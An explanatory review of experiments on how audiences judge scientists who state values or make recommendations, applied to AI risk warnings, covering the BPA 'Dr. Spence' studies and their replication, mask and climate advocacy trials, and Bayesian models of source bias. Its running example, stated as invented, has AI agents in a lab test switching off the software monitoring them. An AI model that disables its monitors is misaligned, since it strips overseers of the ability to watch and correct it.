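# How audiences respond to AI risk messages framed as moral concern or as evidence

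## What it means to discount a moral message

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) can present the danger as a moral concern or as a finding based on evidence. The choice matters a good deal for warnings of existential risk from AI (human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control), because hardly any listeners can check such claims and most will judge them partly by who makes them. To *discount* a message is to give it less weight because of how the speaker frames it or who sends it. Psychologists have studied how audiences judge speakers since the 1950s, but experiments on messages about AI date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and few directly test whether audiences discount moral warnings. Experiments on scientists in other fields have had mixed results on whether stating their values makes audiences trust them less.

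Suppose a researcher wants to warn the public about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which their makers cannot reliably control. The warning could run in any of these ways (the test result is invented):

- As a moral frame: "It is wrong to gamble with other people's lives, and companies that sell AI agents they cannot control are doing just that."
- As an evidence frame: "In a laboratory test, 12 of 40 AI agents switched off the software that was monitoring them."
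- As a finding with a recommendation: "In a laboratory test, 12 of 40 AI agents switched off the software that was monitoring them. Companies should not sell these agents until outside inspectors have passed them."

A moral frame presents an issue as a matter of right and wrong, or of the speaker's values. An evidence frame bases the message on findings, incidents or measurements. The recommendation about inspectors introduces another distinction, which applies to messages in either frame. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (Agley, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) separates "cognitive" (or descriptive) claims about what is likely true from "normative" claims about what people should do, given that information. In the paper's example, I may believe you that a pool of water is safe to jump into and still stay out because I have a phone in my pocket. Unlike "it is safe",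 "you should jump in" presumes something about my interests.

Someone who hears about the 12 agents can likewise believe everything she is told, including the number, and still reject the inspectors because she wants the agents soon and thinks inspection is slow.

Not all normative claims are moral. "Companies should wait for the inspectors, because recalls are expensive" is a recommendation in a practical frame, meaning it is based on cost, efficiency or feasibility rather than right and wrong. Moral frames also usually contain descriptive claims. The moral version above includes the claim that companies cannot control what they sell, without any evidence for it. If an audience believes that version less than the one with the test result, the moral language may have put them off, or they may have had less evidence to judge by.

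### The parts of credibility

Source credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker has expertise (skill and knowledge in the relevant field), integrity (honesty, consistency and adherence to ethical standards) and benevolence (the intention to do the listener good). *Public Trust in Science* (Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos, 2026), a review of 124 studies, traces this three-part scheme to work by Mayer and colleagues in 1995. It also criticizes researchers for using "trust", "credibility" and "trustworthiness" inconsistently, so that scales with the same name may measure different things.

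Researchers differ on whether morality counts as integrity or benevolence. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) had 237 people read an invented blog post by a scientist about his own drug study and rate him on 18 pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups. "Competent" and "qualified" went with expertise, and "honest" and "sincere" with integrity. "Moral" and "ethical" went with "considerate" and "responsible" in the third group, which Hendriks and colleagues named benevolence. Iordanou and colleagues, however, count a sense of morality and justice as part of integrity. The same audience reaction to a moral frame could therefore shift the "integrity" score on one questionnaire and the "benevolence" score on another.

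Hendriks and colleagues dropped one pair of adjectives, "impartial–partial", because it fitted none of the groups. That omission is a problem here because a speaker could score well on all three parts and still strike the audience as partisan, and partisanship is the best reason a sensible listener has to discount a warning.

### When a listener has good reason to discount

Textbooks on argument traditionally class an attack on the speaker as a fallacy, because an argument should be judged on its own merits. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a more recent view that it is often reasonable to consider who is speaking. The reasoning is Bayesian, meaning that it follows the probability rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. A listener treats the warning as evidence and asks how likely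 this speaker would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not.

In an example with made-up numbers, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI danger is real. She then hears a warning from one of three speakers.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | about 31% |
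| Committed | 95% | 90% | about 10.5% |
| Has reasons to stay silent | 60% | 5% | about 57% |

In an example with 1,000 possible dangers, 100 are real. The even-handed speaker warns of 80 of the real dangers and 180 of the 900 false ones, so 31% of her 260 warnings are right. The committed speaker gives 95 correct warnings and 810 false ones, so about 10.5% are right. The speaker with reasons to stay silent gives 60 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so 57% are right.

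The committed speaker need not have lied, and she misses fewer real dangers than either of the other speakers. But the listener learns little from her warning, because she would nearly always have given it even if there were no danger. The listener would learn more from her silence, which would lower their belief in the danger from 10% to about 5%.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) drew the underlying distinction between a source's expertise and its bias, using the example of a used-car salesman. He may know exactly what his cars are worth and still quote too high a price, because he profits if buyers believe him. A buyer who knows roughly how much he adds can subtract it. But a yes-or-no warning has no amount to subtract, so a listener can only give it less weight.

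Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, built this sort of reasoning into a general model of political speech. A biased source asserts whatever suits its side. An unbiased source reports the truth if it is expert and guesses if it is not. Write *b* for the listener's probability that the source is biased and *e* for her probability that it is expert. For a source whose bias, if it has one, leans towards warning, the chances in the table become:

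- if the danger is real: *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 + *e*)/2
- if it is not: *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *e*)/2

When *b* is 0 and *e* is 0.6, these probabilities are 80% and 20%, as for the even-handed speaker. Raising perceived commitment, *b*, to 0.85 while holding expertise fixed changes them to 97% and 88%. The warning then moves the listener from 10% to only about 11%, so it loses nearly all its value.

If a speaker has reasons to stay silent, the chance of a correct warning and the chance of a false alarm both shrink by the same factor, 1 − *b*. The ratio between them is the same as for an unbiased source with the same expertise, so on this model a warning against one's own side and a neutral expert's warning are equally strong evidence. The 57% in the table also assumes that a reluctant speaker waits for stronger evidence before warning and so gives proportionally fewer false alarms. That may be true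 of some reluctant speakers, but reluctance alone does not guarantee it.

Young and de-Wit also checked whether people reason along these lines. In their first study, 145 British participants read short dialogues in which James tells Anne that a new government policy will be beneficial or harmful, and names his source. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and was either neutral or a regular supporter of the governing party or the opposition. Participants estimated what Anne should believe. Experts swayed them more than non-experts, neutral sources more than biased ones, and sources who spoke against their own side more than those who spoke for it. The model accounted for 95% of the variation in average answers across the 12 conditions. It overstated the benefit of neutrality by about four points on a 100-point scale and understated the benefit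 of speaking against one's own side by about as much.

Those are good results for a model with no adjustable parameters, though the study used an imaginary country to keep out real loyalties, and strict memory checks removed nearly a third of the original sample. A more important limitation is that nobody in the dialogues used moral language. Participants were told directly that a source "normally always" supported one party. The study supports the step from perceived bias to weaker belief, but it did not test whether moral wording makes a source seem biased, which the case for a moral discount also requires.

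Two further points from the model matter for AI warnings. The first is that bias can be sincere. Young and de-Wit distinguish people who distort the truth on purpose from people whose information or reasoning has led them to one side, and *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* similarly distinguishes a source that might intend to deceive from one with a skewed perspective. An audience can therefore think a campaigner is honest and still barely change its views. The second is that people infer bias from claims they find implausible. Someone who thinks human extinction by AI is far-fetched will tend to find anyone who warns of it less credible, whether or not the warning is in moral terms, so a low credibility rating for such a speaker is not enough to show that moral wording lowered it.

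### When concern raises trust

A moral message can also make a listener trust the speaker more. If she wonders whether the speaker has her interests at heart, an open statement of the speaker's values on the question (a *values disclosure*) may reassure her. Agley and colleagues suspect that benevolence matters more for recommendations than for facts, because a recommendation can go against what the listener wants. They point to German research in which people trusted scientists mainly for their expertise and distrusted them when they seemed not to mean well.

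Hendriks and colleagues offer some support for this. In their third study, 137 people used a seven-point scale to rate six people who might have written a blog post about neurology. Two were university neurologists. One championed science that benefits the whole of society and wanted his research to help patients. The other was accused of releasing a drug for his company without adequate research into its side effects, with profit as his main concern. The first scored higher on benevolence (5.87 against 1.88), integrity (5.67 against 2.41) and expertise (5.91 against 4.74), although the descriptions gave no reason to think that he knew more neurology.

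So good will can influence the other judgements. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is a reward for caring and how much is a penalty for greed, because there was no comparison author whose motives were left unstated. The raters also learned of the author's aims from a third party, and a speaker who announces her own good intentions may do less well.

Scientists have room to improve how people see their integrity and benevolence. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people, who rated scientists 4.02 out of 5 for competence but only 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness to other people's views. AI scientists are seen more negatively than scientists in general or climate scientists, according to a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025 that Walter and colleagues (2025) describe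 in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*. This was chiefly because respondents thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. An AI researcher who shows concern about those consequences might partly repair this perception, or might confirm it by admitting that her field is dangerous.

Whether a listener takes moral language as a sign of goodwill or bias probably depends on whose values it expresses. Cologna and colleagues cite earlier findings that people trust scientists more when they feel the scientists share their values. A parent who hears an AI researcher speak of a duty to protect children may see the researcher as an ally. An investor in AI companies who hears the same researcher call profit wicked has more reason to see an opponent. A listener may also have both reactions, convinced that the speaker cares about her and would have said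 the same thing whatever the facts.

### What a study can measure

"Did the moral message work?" therefore has several answers, and studies of AI messages differ in which one they look for.

The speaker's credibility is the most direct test of a discount, but it can be measured in several ways. Agley and colleagues asked separately how credible the scientist was, how credible the research was, whether participants trusted the information they were shown, and whether they would trust other information from the same author. Belief in the risk needs its own measure, since a listener can think poorly of a speaker and still believe a good finding. Support for a policy is also separate. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may want strict rules because she considers 2% far too high, while someone who puts it at 20% may think regulation useless.

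Willingness to compromise gets less attention. A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder ties to fundamental right and wrong, and people with such convictions may show *consequence insensitivity*, keeping a view regardless of its benefits or harms. If a moral frame turns mild supporters of AI rules into convinced ones, that may count as a success for a campaigner but not for a legislator who needs those supporters to accept half of what they asked for.

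Finally, people's actions can diverge from their attitudes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of this. AI chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and the researchers recorded both what people thought of a petition and whether they signed it with their real name and email address. The first experiment compared 15 versions of the chatbot. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Packing the conversation with information about the issue changed attitudes most but raised signing least, by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a strategy that combined all the others.

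Fifteen versions and eight strategies are a small sample for a correlation, and 16 points is still a large effect, so these results don't show that evidence is useless for getting people to act. The causes also did not include AI risk, and the researchers did not compare moral wording with factual wording. A plausible reason for the split is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did. If AI warnings work the same way, an evidence frame could persuade doubters in a survey while a moral frame brings supporters to a meeting. Two studies could then favor different frames without either being wrong.

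### Contrasts that resemble moral against evidence

Most research on AI messages consists of survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages. These experiments seldom compare moral wording with factual wording, though the comparisons they do make often look similar.

Some studies compare alarming messages with calm ones. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), one group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks to society, included to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all. Alarm is separate from moral framing, since an alarming article may be entirely factual and a moral appeal may be calm.

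Other studies compare distant harms with near ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) tested themes such as jobs, children and existential risk on 1,063 respondents. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi gave 10,800 participants headlines about catastrophe, AI's present effects on society or AI's benefits, and measured what worried them. A March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab, described in the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, also varied the kind of harm and measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act. If extinction does worse than harm to children in a test like these, the reason may be that people find extinction remote, unlikely or too large to do anything about. That result would not count against moral language, because a message about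 children probably contains more of it.

The speaker's interest can also affect how an audience receives a message, but its effect is hard to isolate. A company executive who warns about her own product differs from a professor in motive, inside knowledge and what the audience expected to hear, even if both use the same words. Message testers also tend to change several things at once, for good practical reasons. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found in focus groups that a real example of harm was needed to make catastrophic risk plausible. In the round that introduced a real incident, however, the script also granted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result.

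Agley and colleagues compared describing with recommending, using a social media post about face masks that either did or did not go on to say what people should do. This is different from comparing moral messages with evidence, because a recommendation may rest on duty or on convenience. A comparison of moral with practical arguments may contain no evidence on either side. In studies of *moral reframing*, where a speaker argues for a position from the audience's values instead of her own, both versions of the message are moral.

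As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to cross moral and evidence frames in warnings about catastrophic AI risk and also measure the speaker's credibility. Such an experiment would need four messages from the same speaker about the same danger: a bare warning, the warning with a moral sentence, the warning with a finding, and the warning with both. Comparing the last two would show whether expressing moral concern makes a speaker who offers evidence less credible. The closest existing experiments concern scientists in other fields, where researchers added a statement of values to a finding without changing the finding itself.

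## Scientists who state their values before giving a finding

Two of these experiments came out of an argument among philosophers of science. The traditional view, called the value-free ideal, is that social and political values may guide what scientists study and what governments do with the results, but must not affect how scientists weigh evidence. Most philosophers of science now reject this view, partly because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. A toxicologist who cares most about public health may call a chemical harmful on evidence that a colleague worried about needless regulation finds too weak, without either of them making a statistical mistake.

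The philosopher Kevin Elliott argues in *Rather Than Being Free of Values, Good Science Is Transparent About Them* that if values enter the science anyway, scientists should announce them. He and David Resnik made a similar proposal in 2014, during a dispute over chemicals that interfere with hormones. They wanted scientists to declare their interests and publish the original data behind their decisions, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Personal value acknowledgments towards better public health policy*. An audience that knows what a scientist cares about can take that into account, and has less reason to suspect a hidden agenda.

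Stephen John takes the opposite view in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, using climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be transparent, or even sincere. Many people believe in the value-free ideal, so they hear an honest statement of values as a confession of bias and stop trusting science that is just as reliable as before. John asks only that scientists avoid "wishful speaking", which is roughly asserting something because it would be useful for people to believe it.

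John's argument reminded Moore (2018) of a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would usually not tell patients that they had cancer. He points out that experts' distrust of the public gets less discussion than the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, calling it a kind of paternalism about knowledge. Concealing values also carries a practical risk, because an audience that discovers them may trust the scientist less than if she had admitted them.

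As part of his case, John predicts that scientists who state their values lose credibility. A survey can test that prediction, though it can't settle what scientists owe the public.

### Dr. Spence's last slide

In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Elliott, McCright and colleagues tested how people respond to a scientist who states his values before giving a finding. The participants were 494 US adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read that a Dr. Riley Spence had spent decades researching chemicals in consumer products, and that scientists disagreed about the health risks of one of them, the plastics additive bisphenol A (BPA). They then saw the final slide of a talk he had given in Washington.

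In one version, the slide opened with the line "Protecting public health should be a top national priority." Spence then said he had examined the evidence on BPA and concluded that it was harming people. Other participants saw a slide on which he gave priority to promoting economic growth, or one with no statement of values. In half of the six versions he concluded that BPA was causing harm, and in the other half that it was not. The versions were otherwise the same.

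Participants rated Spence from 1 to 7 on how competent, credible, expert, honest, intelligent, sincere and trustworthy he seemed. The average of these ratings measures source credibility, though Elliott and colleagues call it "positive affect". It leaves out whether participants thought he meant well.

Compared with stating no values, the growth statement lowered Spence's rating by 0.75 points and the health statement lowered it by 0.31. His conclusion had a larger effect than either statement, as he scored 1.05 points higher when he found harm than when he found none. Adding these effects together, Spence would score about 0.7 points higher if he declared for public health and found BPA harmful than if he stated no values and found it safe.

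On a separate scale, participants rated how much they trusted the scientist to do things like reach conclusions independent of his funders and politics, or report all sides fairly to Congress. The effects had the same pattern and were somewhat larger: −0.89 for growth values, −0.46 for health values and +1.33 for finding harm.

Before seeing the slide, participants had said which they would put first if growth and health conflicted. About 63% chose health. Elliott and colleagues used the answers to split the sample, and estimated the effect of each statement on the credibility rating within each group:

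| Reader's priority | Spence's conclusion | Number of readers | Growth statement | Health statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | No harm | 90 | −0.82* | −0.35 |
| Growth | Harm | 94 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Health | No harm | 165 | −1.16* | −0.04 |
| Health | Harm | 143 | −0.79* | −0.63* |

An asterisk marks an effect that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the statement made no difference.

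The −0.63 in the last row counts most against the idea that shared values protect a speaker. These readers put health first, and Spence reported the danger they presumably worried about. They still rated him lower when he said that he also put health first than when he didn't state his priorities.

### Findings that go against the speaker's values

Elliott and colleagues suspected that readers were judging whether Spence had found what he wanted to find. When a scientist who puts economic growth first concludes that BPA is harmful, wishful thinking is a less likely explanation because the conclusion conflicts with his priorities. The same is true when a scientist who puts health first finds no harm.

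The ratings partly fit this idea. Among readers who favored growth, stating a pro-growth value lowered Spence's rating by 0.82 points when he found BPA safe and by nothing when he found it harmful. Among readers who favored health, stating a pro-health value lowered his rating by 0.63 points when he found harm and by almost nothing when he did not. As Young and de-Wit's model would predict, Spence never rated clearly higher for going against a stated value than for stating none. The exception is that readers who favored health rated a pro-growth Spence 0.79 points lower even when he found harm, and they seem to have done so because they disliked the value itself.

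These comparisons are less secure than the asterisks suggest. The 143 readers in the last row were split among three slides, so the −0.63 compares two groups of about 48, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −1.1. The argument about inconvenient findings depends on the gap between −0.63 and −0.04, which is 0.59 with a standard error of roughly 0.38, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. One comparison on the trust scale is firmer. Health-minded readers lowered their trust by 1.64 points for a pro-growth Spence who found no harm, but by only 0.67 points for one who found harm.

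In a second experiment, with 482 new participants, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation of BPA instead of assessing the science. If people accept that values belong in policy, they should mind a statement of values less in this setting. The growth statement still lowered his credibility by 0.55 points and trust in him by 1.05. The health statement lowered them by 0.02 and 0.27, neither distinguishable from zero. Calling for stronger regulation raised his credibility by 1.24 points.

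Health-minded readers no longer penalized a pro-health Spence who wanted stronger rules (+0.12, also indistinguishable from zero). Growth-minded readers rated the same Spence 0.89 points lower on credibility, though that group had only 67 people and the trust scale showed no clear effect. Elliott and colleagues took these results as moderate support for the idea that values are more acceptable in recommendations, at least when the audience shares them. But the overall penalty for the health statement differs between the experiments by only about 0.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the evidence is weak.

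No group of readers in either experiment clearly viewed Spence more favorably for stating his values. Nautilus' *Should Scientists Publish Their Personal Biases* (2017) summarized the lesson as "Transparency hurts." Elliott and colleagues more cautiously called the results exploratory and noted that their volunteers were younger, more educated, more liberal and more often male than the US public.

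### The replication

Dan Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated the first experiment and published the results in 2022, as Hicks describes in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal* (2023). They used the same slides and twice as many people, 988 US adults from the survey platform Prolific. Prolific matched the sample to the population on age, gender and race but not on politics, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 574 to 248.

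Hicks and Lobato made two main changes to the method. They replaced the original list of adjectives with the questionnaire by Hendriks and colleagues, which also covers benevolence. They also stopped dividing the sample into small groups and estimated each effect using everyone who had answered the necessary questions.

Spence's conclusion again had almost the same effect on readers' ratings. They rated him 5.47 out of 7 when he found harm and 4.48 when he did not. The gap was wider among readers who put health first, but it also appeared among those who favored economic growth.

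The "transparency penalty" did not replicate. Stating either value lowered the rating by an average of 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so the data are compatible with no effect. When Hicks and Lobato applied the same method to the 2015 data, they found a penalty of 0.52 points. The difference between the two estimates is probably too large to be due to chance.

Hicks and Lobato also found no sign that sharing the reader's values helps. Readers who shared Spence's stated priority did rate him 0.47 points higher than readers who did not. But most readers favored health, so most of those who shared his values saw a pro-health Spence, and both kinds of reader preferred him to a pro-growth one. Once they accounted for which value he had stated, the advantage of sharing it fell to 0.11 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The 2015 data also showed no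 clear effect of shared values and a clear effect of which value Spence stated. The supposed benefit of agreement in the original study may therefore have come from how that study divided its sample.

In the replication, Hicks and Lobato forgot to ask participants about their own priorities and had to contact them again between December 2021 and March 2022, weeks or months after the participants had rated Spence. Only 844 answered, and 567 of those had seen a slide that stated a value. Shared values could still have a modest benefit of up to about a third of a point.

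### Which value the scientist states

The "no transparency penalty" result is an average across two statements that had different effects. In the replication, readers rated Spence about 0.65 points higher when he stated a pro-health value than when he stated a pro-growth one. The published averages imply that, compared with stating no values, the growth statement lowered his rating by about 0.4 points and the health statement raised it by about 0.2. In the original experiment, both statements lowered his rating, but the growth statement lowered it more.

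In both studies, people thought better of a scientist who reported harm from BPA, and they preferred one who spoke up for health to one who spoke up for growth. The results differ on whether speaking up for health is better or worse than stating no values. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic may have made a difference, because by late 2021 Americans were used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. The new questionnaire may also have contributed, since a statement about health could make Spence seem kinder without making him seem more expert. But the questionnaire can't explain much, because readers who rated him highly on one part of credibility nearly always rated him highly on the others.

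Hicks's more general explanation is that most people, including those who would put growth first in a national budget, think that protecting health is part of what research on toxic chemicals is for. They therefore see a scientist who states that aim as doing the job properly, and one who wants to promote growth as bringing in an outside aim. When people read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden, it lost standing with Trump voters but not with Biden voters. Hicks explains this the same way, saying that the two groups saw different aims behind the endorsement. The idea fits these results, but Hicks proposed it after seeing them, and neither BPA study asked readers what they thought the research was for.

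*Lying increases trust in science*, a philosophical paper, proposes a related principle, that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. On this view, a toxicologist's commitment to public health would count as good news. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* recommends that scientists be clear and open about their values, but the BPA results suggest this advice will suit some scientists much better than others.

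The evidence supports John's prediction less well, at least for BPA. John assumes that people expect scientists to meet the value-free ideal and trust them less when they don't. In *Developing Measures of Public Perceptions of Values in Science*, belief in the ideal did not correlate with general trust in science. This is only indirect evidence, because people could trust science in general and still trust a particular scientist less for admitting to having values. John was also writing about climate science, which divides audiences politically far more than plastics do.

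### An AI researcher who declares for safety

Suppose an AI researcher opens a talk by saying that preventing harm from AI should be a top national priority, and then reports that 12 of 40 agents in her test switched off the software monitoring them. She resembles the version of Spence who favored public health and found harm. If the BPA results carried over, her opening statement would lower her average rating across all readers by about 0.3 points at worst, and might raise it slightly. Either effect would be small compared with the effect of her finding.

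Whether these findings apply to AI researchers depends partly on what the audience thinks an AI researcher's job is. Toxicologists look for poisons as part of their ordinary work, but most AI researchers build AI, so a listener might take a stated commitment to safety as a sign of conscience or as a sign that the speaker has joined a campaign.

The closest experiment on AI is encouraging, though it did not involve a warning. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, Yang, Arpan and colleagues (2025) gave 694 American adults a first-person story by a medical scientist who was developing AI to diagnose disease. One version stressed the wish to help others, another achievement, and a third no particular value. According to SciComm Bites' *Trust me, I'm a doctor*, the altruistic version raised ratings of competence, benevolence, integrity and general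 trustworthiness, while the achievement version raised only competence. The altruistic version made liberals and moderates identify more with the scientist, but it did not have this effect on conservatives. Most participants were white, female and liberal.

That scientist was offering people something useful, along with a story about a sick child. The AI risk researcher brings bad news, and a listener who doubts it can attribute her finding to the values she stated.

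The advantage of reporting harm may not carry over to AI risk messages either. Participants in the BPA studies had just read that people already suspected the chemical of being dangerous, so Spence's finding of harm was easy to believe. A report of misbehaving AI agents may benefit in the same way, but a warning of human extinction may not, at least among listeners who find the idea far-fetched.

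Spence also stated his values mildly. He ranked two respectable goals, whereas someone who says "it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives" is accusing others of doing so. His slide gave no data, so readers had little to judge besides his character. If a researcher shows her data, readers can judge that too, and her values might matter less to them.

Political views could also affect how audiences react. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), with 7,800 participants, confirms that American liberals trust scientists more than conservatives do, and both BPA samples had too few conservatives. American reactions may not hold elsewhere, either. *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust* (Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald, 2024) found that people across ten countries rated scientists who engaged in public activism as more trustworthy.

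On a topic that divides people, the audience's existing attitudes may matter more than they did for BPA. Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021), in *When research is me-search*, showed 314 Germans a proposal by a Dr. Lohr to study how people treat queer employees at work. Lohr mentioned being homosexual, and so personally affected by the research, in one version and being neither in the other. Readers with warm attitudes to LGBTQ issues trusted Lohr more when Lohr was personally affected. This made no clear difference among readers with cooler attitudes, but the sample was so sympathetic overall that even they were on the favorable side of the scale. Across this study and a second on veganism, Altenmüller and colleagues found that a personal stake reduced trust among people with unfavorable attitudes.

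On average, readers trusted Lohr more as a person when the topic was personal (4.92 against 4.66 out of 6), but they did not expect the findings to be noticeably more credible (4.15 against 4.04). This suggests that an audience may like a scientist's motives without being more inclined to believe the findings. However, a personal stake is different from a statement of values, and Lohr had no results to report yet.

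## Scientists who say what should be done

Scientists can reveal their values by recommending what should be done, even if they never mention those values. The first BPA experiment suggested that audiences penalize scientists for revealing their values, but its replication did not. If audiences do react this way, they might also penalize scientists who make recommendations.

Agley and colleagues expected this. In September 2022, they showed 1,526 US adults a Facebook-style post about a real April 2020 study of face masks. Everyone read that masks could slow the spread of COVID-19 and reduce hospitalizations and deaths. For 778 of them, the post also included the study's recommendation that everyone in the US should start wearing masks immediately. The post stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and participants who then answered a question about it incorrectly had to read it again.

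| Average rating | Finding only | Finding and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the scientist (1–7) | 4.87 | 4.96 |
| Credibility of the research (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.98 |
| Trust in this information (1–7) | 5.03 | 5.11 |
| Trust in information from this author (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.74 |
| Trust in science and scientists generally (1–5) | 3.72 | 3.72 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and the four nonzero estimates favor the recommendation. The confidence intervals are also narrow, and on the seven-point questions they allow for a loss of at most 0.12 points. Agley and colleagues concluded that they had apparently been wrong.

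They had also planned to check whether the effect depended on politics, which participants reported on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). It did on one of five measures, trust in information from this author (β = 0.05, 95% CI 0.00 to 0.10, P = .04). The recommendation's effect on trust became 0.05 points less favorable with each step toward the conservative end. According to the model, the recommendation raised trust by about a quarter of a point among the most liberal participants, made no difference near the middle of the scale, and lowered it by about a quarter of a point among the most conservative.

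This is weak evidence. If politics made no difference on any of the five measures, there would still be up to a 23% chance of at least one result below .05, though somewhat less because the measures overlap. A standard correction for five tests would require a P value below .01. The other three questions about the post showed differences in the same direction, but the same people answered all of them within a few minutes, so this adds little evidence. The effect is also small compared with that of politics. The most conservative participants trusted the author between two and three points less than the most liberal ones, whichever post they saw.

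The choice of topic limits the main result more than it limits the interaction. By September 2022, Americans had been hearing scientists recommend masks for more than two years. Readers who saw only the finding could easily have inferred the recommendation, so the experiment may have compared a stated recommendation with an assumed one. Agley and colleagues also tested only one exposure, and they wondered whether effects too small for them to detect might add up over many posts.

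### Nuclear plants and flu shots

John Kotcher and colleagues had already tested a wider range of recommendations about climate change in a 2014 experiment, which they published in 2017. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* reports that there were 1,235 participants. Each read a short biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given.

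PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists six versions of the post. Wilson reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, called for action in general, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants, or called for more nuclear plants. Only the call for nuclear plants lowered his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. No version lowered the credibility of scientists in general. With about 200 people per version, however, the experiment could have missed other small losses.

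Wilson lost credibility when he recommended building nuclear plants, but not noticeably when he recommended limiting emissions from coal plants. Both positions are equally specific, which counts against PsyPost's conclusion that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific position. Kotcher and colleagues suggested another reason. Some people wrongly believe that nuclear power is a major cause of climate change, and they could reasonably conclude that a scientist who offers it as a solution does not know what he is talking about. On that account, Wilson lost credibility mainly because he seemed mistaken, rather than because he took a position.

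Several of the same researchers then tested more topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 US adults an extract from a newspaper opinion piece by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. A third read only about the dangers. The rest also read a proposal for a new law, either mild or likely to divide people. Participants then rated Wilson on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and care for society, and later said how controversial they found his proposal.

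| Wilson's proposal | Rated controversy (out of 5) | Change in credibility compared with dangers only |
|---|---|---|
| Signs about hand washing and flu | 1.96 | +0.22 |
| Severe weather alerts | 2.36 | +0.28* |
| Warning labels on marijuana | 2.77 | −0.05 |
| Tax rebates for solar panels | 2.84 | +0.29* |
| Limits on coastal development | 3.20 | +0.26* |
| Limits on medical marijuana | 3.25 | +0.17 |
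| Binding climate rules | 3.51 | +0.01 |
| Compulsory yearly flu shots for all Americans | 3.64 | −0.38* |

Asterisks again mark changes that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The credibility scale ran from 1 to 8, one point more than intended, because of a programming error that affected everyone equally.

Three of the eight proposals made Wilson more credible and one made him less so, each by a modest fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual spread in people's ratings). The gains may not come from the recommendations themselves. In the flu example that Beall and colleagues print, Wilson also says that his own research and that of many other experts supports his proposal, and that it would protect Americans. Readers of the version that described only the dangers saw neither the extra claim of evidence nor the stated concern for the public.

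Comparing the two proposals on the same topic largely avoids this problem. Wilson scored 0.60 points lower when proposing compulsory flu shots than hand-washing signs, and 0.28 lower when proposing binding climate rules than solar rebates. Wilson scored equally well with both severe weather proposals, and 0.22 higher with the more controversial marijuana proposal than with the other.

### A professor and his garden

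Dutch readers found a climate scientist slightly more credible when he made a recommendation. For *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) adapted an article from a Dutch website where scientists answer the public's questions about climate. The article explained that replacing garden tiles with plants cools cities and reduces flooding. In January 2025, 996 respondents from a national survey panel read either a neutral version or one in which the author, an invented Professor Ben van Weel, told everyone to "get rid of those garden tiles" and said the government should do more to encourage it.

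Van Sebille and colleagues had predicted no difference. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group, but it was higher for the advocating version (p = 0.005), by about 0.16 points based on the published figures. That result depends on combining respondents who saw the article with a bar chart and those who saw it with a photograph. No two of the four separate groups clearly differed.

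The gain was largest for how sensitive van Weel seemed and smaller for a few other qualities, such as his concern for society. Ratings of his expertise, competence and trustworthiness did not clearly change. Readers thus seem to have liked him more without thinking he knew more, much as readers of Dr. Lohr's proposal did.

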